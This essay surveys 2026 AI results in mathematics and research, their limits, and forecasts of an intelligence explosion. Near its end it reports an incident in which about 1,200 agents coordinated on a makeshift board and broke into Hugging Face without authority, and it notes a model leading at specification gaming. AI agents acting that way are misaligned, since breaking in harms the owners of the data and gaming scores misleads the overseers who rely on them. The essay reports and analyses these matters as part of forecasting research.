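A model can't have memorised the answer to a problem that nobody had solved, so open problems avoid one weakness of ordinary benchmarks. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Thirty-two of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results, which is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025.

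Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples to conjectures made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The results would be less impressive if the systems had mostly searched through cases to find such counterexamples. The new proofs also come from distant parts of mathematics. Faisal mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns prime numbers, by Levent Alpöge working with Claude, and one by OpenAI about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move.

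Models have done similar work outside pure mathematics. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert up to about a day. It got 49 right, for less than $3 each on average. The researchers first marked several of its answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in the human solutions.

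*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Experts had examined the scheme for two years without finding the attack. The model took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing.

Companies are more likely to announce a success than a failure, so an isolated result like the attack on HAWK doesn't show how often models succeed. The physics study is better evidence because it reports every problem the model attempted. The mathematics count also has a known total, but it doesn't show how many of the 68 unsolved problems anyone had seriously tried to solve with AI.

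The models behind these results also write software and answer questions about history, and nobody needed to design a separate system for each field. Specialised systems might have done the work more cheaply, and Goldfeder and colleagues expect such systems to beat general ones, using AlphaFold as their example.

A language model is also largely free of the burden of knowledge, because its pretraining covers every subject at once. It might therefore perform well across many subjects mostly because it was trained on all of them, with little transfer from one to another.

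The fields also have a lot in common. These successes, like von Neumann's, all involve problems that can be put into mathematical form, so they are weaker evidence about biology or novels. The problem was also already stated in every case. Faisal reports that the competition's organisers see the same abilities in these proofs as in ARC-AGI-3, including working out a goal. The claim about goals seems wrong for famous conjectures, because mathematicians had written the goal down long before.

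### Where the same models do badly

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether models can invent a method, which is different from proving a stated theorem. Researchers had recently published a paper on a training technique in which a model teaches itself using its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI asked models that had never seen that paper to find a technique that worked as well, and let them run experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The best attempt, by GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the published technique's gain.

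The test compared the models' results with those of a single successful paper. Most human researchers who set out to invent a training method probably don't match a published success either, so the test doesn't show that the models are worse than a typical researcher. Two newer models, which had learned about the technique during training, did better but still didn't fully match it, so the earlier models lacked more than the idea itself.

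In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* lists a lack of creativity and judgement among the agents' limitations. Psychologists working outside their own topic had a similar weakness in Schunn and Anderson's study.

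Judging other people's ideas is also hard for the models. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' verdict 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. The model's score could be luck, since random guessing on 92 pairs would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time.

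Newer models did no better. Sarah Wang reran the test in November and reported the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, scored below chance, and two other new models scored near chance. A model can therefore excel at ARC-AGI-3 and show almost no ability on TASTE, even though both might seem to require good judgement.

Results on everyday office work lie in between. Epoch AI gave models some of its staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marked the work by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. This doesn't mean that they could do 65% of the tasks, because a plan that meets two-thirds of the requirements may still be useless if it lacks a budget.

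### How easily someone can check the answer

One explanation is that models do well where it is easy to tell whether an answer is right. Easy checking could help during training, because reinforcement learning needs a way to score the model's attempts, and during use, because the model can try many approaches and keep the one that succeeds.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of finding a correct proof on each attempt. With 300 independent attempts and a reliable way to check them, it has a 95% chance of finding at least one. Without a way to check them, it can't tell which proofs, if any, are correct. If each attempt instead had to be tested with an expensive experiment, and the budget covered only 20, the chance of success would fall to 18%. A model with the same low rate of good ideas in both fields could therefore seem much more capable in mathematics than at inventing training methods.

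Feedback seems to matter for people too, as the contrast between chess masters and Tetlock's political experts suggested.

Epoch AI's test is consistent with this explanation because its experiments, although they showed whether a training method worked, were slow and costly. A newer model, Fable, did introduce new ideas on a related task with quick, clear scores, which was to train a small image-recognition program as fast as possible. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable went further than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which mostly made small adjustments to the best existing program, such as shortening the training schedule. Fable also led at "specification gaming", which means getting a high score in ways that the task's designers didn't intend, and which clear scores can also encourage.

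Poor results on hard-to-check tasks may also partly reflect poor measurement. If human judges agree with the experts only 77% of the time, some of the "wrong" answers in *TASTE* may be reasonable opinions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that they were also improving on tasks that are hard to score (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

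### How much the models had to learn from

In its April paper, the Foundation proposed a second condition, that reasoning models can automate a field only if they also have enough knowledge of it. It contrasted them with people, whose reasoning it said "is *not* bound by domain knowledge". This overstates how well people reason without such knowledge. For example, the chemists who had to advise on Soviet farming reasoned much more like students than like specialists.

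Models may be so good at mathematics partly because mathematicians have published a huge number of proofs. But the literature on training AI models is also enormous, and it wasn't enough for the models in Epoch AI's test. The amount of published material better explains how models do on research proposals, because people rarely write down why they abandoned one idea and pursued another.

The results can be set out by both conditions. The entries for training material are rough judgements, since developers don't publish what they use.

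| Task | Can the model check its answer cheaply? | Relevant training material | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations in physics | Mostly | A lot | 49 of 50 correct |
| ARC-AGI-3 games | Yes | Little, unless developers built similar games | 100% |
| Inventing a training method | No, experiments are expensive | A lot | 15% of the human gain |
| Judging safety proposals | No | Little | About chance |

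On this evidence, ease of checking predicts success better than the amount of training material does. But there is only one task of each kind, and the tasks differ in many other ways. Companies also spend the most on fields where checking is easy, so those fields end up with the most practice problems.

### Whether there is a real limit on generality

The third explanation is that current models lack an ability people have, such as inventing new concepts, and that neither more data nor better feedback will supply it. In April the Foundation wrote that machines capable of efficiently adapting and producing "paradigm-shifting innovation" were well out of reach.

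Such predictions have a poor record. The Foundation's forecast about action efficiency failed within six months. Those who believe in the limit can reply that solving a famous conjecture isn't a new paradigm, and that may be true. But if people respond to each success by redefining the limit as whatever machines still can't do, no result could refute the claim that it exists.

The best evidence for a real limit would be a task on which models kept failing while ordinary experts succeeded, despite plenty of training material and easy, reliable checks. None of the failures described here meets all those conditions. The *TASTE* results come closest to suggesting a lasting weakness, because the scores didn't rise as the models improved at other things. But nobody seems to have trained a model extensively on that kind of judgement and found that it couldn't learn. Another possible limit is whether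 models can choose which questions to ask, and the work on open problems doesn't test this because people chose the problems. Some of the most important discoveries, like Brock's bacteria in hot springs, came from questions that few others thought worth asking.

### What finished systems can't reveal

Suppose one company builds a model that learns new games quickly, and another trains a less able learner on a million games that resemble those in ARC-AGI-3. Both models might score 99% on the benchmark, and no one could tell them apart from the scores alone. Under Chollet's definition, though, the first is far more intelligent, because it had much less relevant experience.

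Keeping the games secret doesn't solve this problem, because a developer can train a model on games of the same type without seeing the secret ones. The Foundation thinks something like this happened with its earlier tests. When it gave Google's Gemini 3 grids of numbers, the model used the correct ARC colour for each number in its reasoning, although nobody had told it that the numbers stood for colours or that this was an ARC test. The Foundation couldn't tell whether Google had deliberately trained the model for the test.

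Scores on the two latest tests also differ suspiciously. Inkling 2 Small, a model from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, which uses the older kind of puzzle, but 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. Training on similar puzzles would explain the gap, but the model may instead lack the exploration skills and long memory that ARC-AGI-3 also requires. A narrow system can also do fairly well on the older puzzles. In the 2026 competition, a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.7% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2.

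New tasks give only limited evidence of whether skill transfers. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a video game released after the model's training data ended. But the game is a sequel, and players had been writing about the original for years. Open problems have the same weakness. The answer to the Riemann hypothesis was new, but the models may have been trained on thousands of similar proofs, and outsiders can't tell how much the solution differed from those.

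Developers could settle much of this by publishing their training data, or by letting independent researchers search it for material that resembles a test. Better still, they could train two copies of a leading model, leave one whole field out of one copy's training, and measure how quickly that copy then learns it. The controlled experiments described earlier did something similar with small models, but no company has published such a test on a model that can solve open problems.

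## What the evidence implies for forecasts of general machine intelligence

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. Each machine could design a better one, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". Lifeboat Foundation's *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* reprints the opening of Chollet's 2017 essay against the idea. Chollet cites a 2015 survey in which 29% of AI researchers thought an explosion likely or highly likely, and another 21% thought it a serious possibility.

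Good's argument for an intelligence explosion requires a machine to be skilled only at AI research, although he imagined one that could do everything. A machine that was superb at AI research but hopeless at chemistry could still design a better successor, so an explosion could happen even if skills never transferred between fields. Transfer matters more for what the resulting machines could do outside AI research.

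### Chollet's case and Yudkowsky's reply

Apart from the no-free-lunch theorem, Chollet had four main arguments. Yudkowsky answered them passage by passage in the reply that MIRI published.

Chollet first argues that a mind works only within an environment. He says that improving a brain without improving its body, upbringing and surroundings is like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting more output. Children who grow up in the wild, without human culture, don't develop human intelligence. Yudkowsky agrees that every mind needs some experience, but says this doesn't mean it needs a lot. Children have always grown up among other people, so there was no selection pressure for the ability to develop intelligence without them.

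His main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go. Human masters learn from stronger players and a huge store of recorded games. AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, and in three days it was far better than any human. But a computer can play Go against itself millions of times and determine the winner each time, and chemistry and politics have no equivalent. The models that recently solved open problems in mathematics learned from human writing first, so Chollet is right that they depend on culture, but they have also gone beyond it.

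Chollet also points out that people with extremely high IQs rarely achieve extraordinary things. If the brain were what limits us, he says, these people would solve problems everyone thought unsolvable and take over the world. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Yudkowsky quotes, responded by naming von Neumann, Newton and Einstein as counterexamples. Yudkowsky himself answers that human brains are all nearly the same, and even Einstein's wasn't 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster than anyone else's. Judging from human geniuses what a far greater intelligence could do would be like concluding that humans can't reach the Moon because the smartest chimpanzees don't build rockets.

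This is range restriction again. If people's brains differ only slightly, IQ could be a poor guide to achievement among people even if a much better brain would make an enormous difference. The studies of the top 1% also count against Chollet, because higher scores predicted more patents and academic posts even within that group. But no study of people can show what a mind far outside the human range would achieve.

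Third, Chollet argues that most of our problem-solving ability lies in civilisation, in its books, computers and institutions. He says no individual could build an AI more intelligent than a person, and he expects that no single AI will build one more intelligent than itself. Yudkowsky replies that one machine can outdo a whole civilisation at a task, as Deep Blue did at chess. He adds that Kasparov won a game against thousands of people who discussed their moves online with the help of four chess masters. He thinks people often combine their thinking badly because speech carries so little information.

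How well a group combines what its members know depends on the task, though. Kasparov's opponents had to agree on each move, whereas the Cornish engineers could each try something different and copy whatever worked, and together they built engines far better than Watt's.

Chollet's last argument is that self-improving systems already exist and haven't grown explosively. Better robots help build better robots, larger empires can raise larger armies, and investors can reinvest their profits. In each case, some other constraint eventually limits growth. Chollet thinks science is the closest thing we have to a self-improving AI, and he says physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous 50 years. The news site Mind Matters (2018) reports that he expects intelligence to keep growing at this linear pace.

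Yudkowsky replies that the world economy has grown exponentially because people found ways around obstacles. He broadly accepts that recent scientific progress has been linear, but blames bureaucracy. He also says that feedback loops can run at very different speeds, and gives the atomic bomb as an example of a fast one.

Linear growth adds the same amount each year, exponential growth adds the same percentage, and in an explosion the percentage itself keeps rising. The world economy is a counterexample to Chollet's claim that self-improving systems can't grow exponentially, but steady exponential growth isn't an explosion.

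Dependence on human researchers may be why scientific progress hasn't exploded. Bloom and colleagues found that steady progress needs ever more researchers, and a discovery in physics doesn't produce more physicists. If AI systems did the research, a discovery that made them cheaper to run would immediately provide more researchers. Past science is therefore a poor model for fully automated research, though it is good evidence that ideas get harder to find.

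The computer scientist Boaz Barak took a middle position a few days after Yudkowsky. He agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely makes people influential, and cited William James Sidis, a child prodigy whose later life was a disappointment. But he thought science was accelerating because scientists use their discoveries to build better tools, as when physics helps engineers build the computers that physicists use. He thought simulating many average people at high speed would also accelerate discovery, but he expected the progress to come from better tools instead. Barak and Chollet disagree partly because they measure progress differently. A simulation that once took a year may now take a minute without physicists making important discoveries any more often.

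### Hanson's many small innovations

Robin Hanson's target is what he calls a "local" explosion. A small team with a tiny share of the world's resources finds a powerful new design for an AI system, and within days or months that system outperforms the rest of the world put together. Hanson compares this to the plot of a comic book about a supervillain. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes 15 arguments from Hanson's book against it. The core of his case is roughly this:

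1. Intelligence is skill at many different mental tasks, which depend on many separate parts of a mind.
2. Improving all those parts takes many innovations, most of them small.
3. One small team can't produce innovations faster than everyone else combined.
4. So no single system will suddenly get far ahead of the rest.

Hanson draws an analogy with Google, whose advances in software gave it a big advantage in its own industry but not over every firm in the world (Open Philanthropy, 2016). He thinks intelligence is similarly divided, so an insight in one area won't give an AI an advantage in all of them.

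The first premise fits Thomson's model, in which many unrelated components produce a general factor. But the transformer improved language models' performance on almost every kind of text at once, so it was more like an innovation that helps every industry. The transformer also accounted for most of the measured gain in training efficiency up to 2023, which counts against Hanson's claim that an AI system's overall design matters only modestly.

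His conclusion has held up better than his premises. Google published the transformer, its competitors adopted it, and the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now do about equally well on ARC-AGI-3. A large innovation gives one company a lasting lead only if the others can't copy it. A company could still pull ahead if it found a better design and used it only internally.

Hanson also answers Yudkowsky's comparison with chimpanzees, arguing that humans overtook other primates mainly by sharing culture, which may have needed only a small change in the brain. If he is right, the gap between a chimpanzee and an astronaut is mostly knowledge that people built up over thousands of years, and a slightly better brain wouldn't produce another gap like it.

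This seems to me the best reply to the comparison, but it also gives a reason to expect rapid change from AI. Teaching one student chemistry takes years, while a company can copy a trained model onto thousands of computers. If humans became powerful because they could share what they learned, machines that share it far more easily might become even more powerful.

Hanson makes separate predictions about when the change will come, how fast it will be and who will control it. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* reports his view that human-level AI was at least a century away, though he expected the change to be fast once it started. The world economy now doubles about every 15 years, and *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes his forecast that AI will probably cause a jump to much faster growth, with a transition lasting roughly a decade. He expected the growth to be spread across many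 firms and countries.

In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson compares the fear of one dominant AI to Marx's prediction that a few giant monopolies would take over the economy. He discusses the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal that advanced AI will consist of many narrow services supplied by different firms. Critics replied that a single system trained to do a whole job usually beats separate parts. So far, several competing companies each sell one very broad model, which seems to support the critics' view of the systems and Hanson's view of the firms.

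Hanson was less successful at predicting which methods would work. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of their old debate, lists a disagreement about Cyc, a project to build an AI from a vast database of facts. Hanson thought Cyc was promising and Yudkowsky didn't. Today's leading models learned from text rather than from a database like Cyc's.

### Intelligence and power

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) questions whether the most intelligent machine would also be the most powerful, as many people who worry about an intelligence explosion assume. If intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals in many domains, he says, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Patel thinks power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Physicists don't run the world, and Trevithick, whose high-pressure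 engine helped transform Cornish mining, died in poverty.

The Stalin example doesn't refute the definition. Someone can be powerful because of their position and still score poorly on a measure such as Legg and Hutter's, which adds up the same agent's results across many environments. Stalin achieved his goals from one starting position, and we don't know how he would have done as a farmer in Peru or a clerk in Osaka.

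Patel's practical point holds despite this objection. Companies train models for tasks like coding, and there is no reason to think that skill at coding brings authority over people. He expects automated firms to beat their rivals through ordinary competition, and doesn't expect one AI to outthink everyone. As support, he notes that a country's average IQ correlates strongly with its success, while a person's IQ correlates only modestly with their income. But richer countries can afford more schooling, which raises IQ, so wealth could explain part of the national correlation.

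A reader replied that an AI could have a physicist's understanding and a politician's social skills, and could run as thousands of copies that work together. Those copies might not need the trust and authority that people need to cooperate on a large scale.

Some evidence already suggests that AI agents can cooperate without permission. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work separately on cybersecurity tests, but coordinated on a makeshift message board and broke into the website Hugging Face. They gained access to private information without anyone giving them authority, though this is far less than running a country.

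### Strange intelligence

A graph of exploding intelligence needs a scale for intelligence, but in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue that there is no natural one. Someone could assign weights to many kinds of task and calculate that a machine's intelligence is 3.56, but an equally reasonable set of weights would give a very different number.

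They expect AI to remain "strange", combining superhuman ability at some tasks with mistakes that few people would make, and think this is more likely than machines that are better than us at nearly everything. An image classifier, for example, may recognise thousands of objects but mislabel a picture after a change too small for people to see. They argue that such a mistake doesn't prove that a system lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions don't prove that humans lack it.

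Scott Alexander's essay *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) defends the ordinary idea of intelligence by comparing it with strength. We can't always say which of two athletes is stronger, because one may box better and the other lift more. But we can say that both are stronger than somebody's grandmother, because different kinds of strength are correlated. Alexander imagines a box of steroids with a tight lid. Anyone strong enough to open it can become stronger, so a "strength explosion" makes sense even though strength has no exact scale. He says the analogy shows that an intelligence explosion is a coherent idea, but doesn't show that one will happen.

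Alexander is right that the argument for an intelligence explosion needs only a rough measure of how fast AI research is going, not an exact scale of intelligence. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that skill at one mental task, a fair guide to skill at another in people, can be a very poor guide in machines. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 but below chance at judging research proposals. A forecaster who sees a machine surpass people at mathematics shouldn't assume that it will soon surpass them at everything else.

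### From human specialists to machines

People specialise partly because they learn slowly and die, so the fact that brilliant people are nearly always specialists doesn't show that brilliant machines will be too. If it takes ten years to master a field and a career lasts 40, nobody can master more than four fields, however general their talent. With 1,000 fields, a society needs a total of 10,000 years of study to have one expert in each, and must repeat that study when those experts retire.

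Broad competence in machines doesn't require far transfer, because a company can train one model in 1,000 fields and then copy it. As long as someone can train a machine in each field separately, the finding that chess lessons don't improve children's mathematics is very weak evidence about how broad the machine's competence can become.

Benjamin Jones, the economist who studied the burden of knowledge, makes a similar comparison in *AI in Research & Development* (2026). He says that inventors mostly create by combining things that already exist, and that a model has far more things to combine than any one person. He also mentions GNoME, a specialised Google DeepMind system that proposed about ten times as many stable materials as scientists already knew.

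Training a model in each field separately only works for fields that someone has thought of and can provide practice in. Patel raises this problem in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He argues that companies needn't build practice environments for each skill if models will soon learn on the job by themselves, and that if they won't, they are still far from learning like people.

This is too stark, since people learn both at school and at work. But Patel has identified the jobs for which transfer still matters. A new employee has to learn which customers complain and which machine jams, and no training company can teach that in advance. A model that knew every textbook could therefore still be a poor employee if it lacked both transfer and fast learning.

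### Many cheap attempts

Cheap attempts by AI models should help most with problems that are ripe, meaning that the necessary tools and ideas exist and many scientists each have a small chance of solving them. On these problems, a company may be able to match a large group of scientists by running enough copies of a model.

However, copies of one model may all fail on the same problems. The previous section's example, in which 300 attempts almost guaranteed a proof, assumed an independent 1% chance on every attempt. Suppose instead that a model has a 10% chance on each attempt at a tenth of the problems and no chance on the rest. It will still solve about 1% of the problems on its first attempt, but it can't solve more than 10% of them however often it tries.

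People have different blind spots because they have learned different things. The crystallographer solved the toxicologists' problem because she knew something they didn't. A company could try to imitate this by telling each copy of a model to look for a solution in a different field, such as crystallography or military history. Nobody has shown that such hints would help a model as much as the hint in the fortress experiment helped students, but they would be inexpensive to test.

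More attempts can't help much if the information needed to solve a problem isn't available yet. No number of copies of an AI system could have worked out the structure of DNA without the X-ray images or another source of the same information. And as the previous section showed, attempts are only useful if someone can tell which ones succeeded.

### When thinking isn't the slow part

A lot of research consists of waiting. Cells have to grow, patients have to recover or not, and regulators have to read applications. If AI speeds up only the thinking, the waiting soon takes up most of the time. The total speed-up is

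speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

where f is the share of the time spent on thinking and s is how many times faster the thinking becomes. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

A project might need 80 weeks of thinking and 20 weeks of experiments. If the thinking becomes 100 times faster, it takes 0.8 weeks and the whole project takes 20.8 weeks, about 4.8 times as fast as before. Even if the thinking took no time, the project would be only five times as fast.

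| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

Jones makes the same point with an average that gives most weight to the weakest parts. If researchers became infinitely productive at half their tasks and no better at the rest, their overall productivity would only double. He reports that computing became about 10^17 times cheaper over 50 years, while economy-wide productivity only roughly tripled. Similarly, AlphaFold can predict a protein's shape, but drug designers still have to run many experiments.

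Yudkowsky accepted a version of this argument. He guessed that AI researchers who thought 1,000 times faster might make progress only 50 times faster. According to the formula, thinking would then take up about 98% of their work. That could be roughly right for AI research if computing is plentiful, but it would be far too high for a cancer trial.

### When the formula misleads

The formula assumes that people keep doing the same tasks in the same way, only faster. Yudkowsky also guessed that computers 1,000 times as fast would speed up AI research at most fivefold. If thinking makes up 98% of the work, faster computers could bring a gain of only about 2% under the formula. A gain near fivefold would require researchers to change how they work. Yudkowsky expected them to do so, for example by running smaller experiments if they could think faster.

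Better thinking can also make some experiments unnecessary. In the example above, suppose AI helps researchers choose so well that they need only ten weeks of experiments. The project then takes 10.8 weeks and is 9.3 times as fast as before, a speedup the original calculation ruled out. Simulations could replace more of the remaining experiments, and researchers with enough equipment could run several at the same time.

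The formula can also be too optimistic. Fast thinking may produce more ideas than a laboratory can test, and people may have to spend time checking the AI's work. Jones points out that 98% is an excellent exam score but useless for a rocket if the other 2% makes it explode. The formula also gives the time needed for a fixed amount of work, but each new discovery may need more work than the last.

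Over longer periods, the biggest problem is that f changes, because as AI improves, it can take over more of the tasks that used to hold research back. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) models AI research with a share of tasks that only people can do, which keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Halving the remaining share doubles the maximum speed in the simple formula with instant thinking. In Tadepalli's model, the same halving raises the maximum almost sixfold, because extra work on some tasks can partly make up for less work on others.

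Tadepalli asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no new computers and no new human researchers. This would need two kinds of improvement:

- *Capability*: AI systems must become able to do more of the tasks, or the remaining human work will hold everything back.
- *Efficiency*: each computer must be able to do more AI research, or the same machines will have to spread their work over ever more tasks.

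Tadepalli calculates a rate of return for capability and another for efficiency, each of which has to be above 1 for progress to keep accelerating. A return of 1 on efficiency, for instance, means that doubling the total research done so far doubles the amount of AI labour available. The best estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, so efficiency is only just above the threshold. Both estimates are very uncertain, and an explosion occurred in 49% of the simulations. It occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

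The model covers only whether AI labour can replace human labour, so we shouldn't read its 49% as the chance of an explosion. The model leaves out the computing needed for experiments and for training new models, which is the kind of bottleneck the simple formula describes.

Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, also consider those bottlenecks. They cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for the return on research effort in three areas of AI. If returns stayed that high after AI had taken over all the research, and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times as fast as today within about 18 months.

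But the size of experiments and the length of training runs may well hinder an intelligence explosion. The limited data suggest that one couldn't happen if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, and nobody knows whether they must. A training run can also take three months or more, though researchers might get around this by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained or by finding ways to train new ones faster.

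Chan and colleagues conclude that AI hasn't yet increased research productivity enough to start an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close. At Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. This shows that f can change quickly, but the figures don't measure how much faster the research went. According to the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, after a period of scepticism in 2025, many experts suddenly began in early 2026 to predict an imminent explosion.

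### How the forecasts stand

| View | What it predicted | How it stands in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chollet (2017) | Roughly linear progress and no explosion | There has been no explosion, but AI has improved much faster than linearly. The length of software task that models can complete has doubled every four to seven months, on the figures Tadepalli uses. |
| Yudkowsky (2017) | Machines could surpass human reasoning as AlphaGo Zero surpassed human Go | Partly borne out. Models have solved problems that defeated mathematicians, but they learned from human writing first and are still weak at some research tasks. |
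| Barak (2017) | Science will keep accelerating as its tools improve | Borne out in mathematics, but not yet clear in laboratory science. |
| Hanson, on timing | Human-level AI is at least a century away | Looks much too late, though people still disagree about what counts as human-level. |
| Hanson, on concentration | No small project will suddenly overtake the rest of the world | Right so far. Three companies have models with similar scores on ARC-AGI-3. |
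| Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) | AI will combine great strengths with strange weaknesses | Right so far. |
| Patel (2026) | Automated firms will gain power through ordinary competition | Too early to tell. |
| Jones (2026) | Tasks that AI can't speed up will limit its effect on research | Not yet tested. Many of the most striking results are in mathematics, which needs no laboratory. |
| Chan and colleagues (2026) | An explosion driven by better software is possible | Unresolved. By their own account, AI hadn't reached the threshold by September. |
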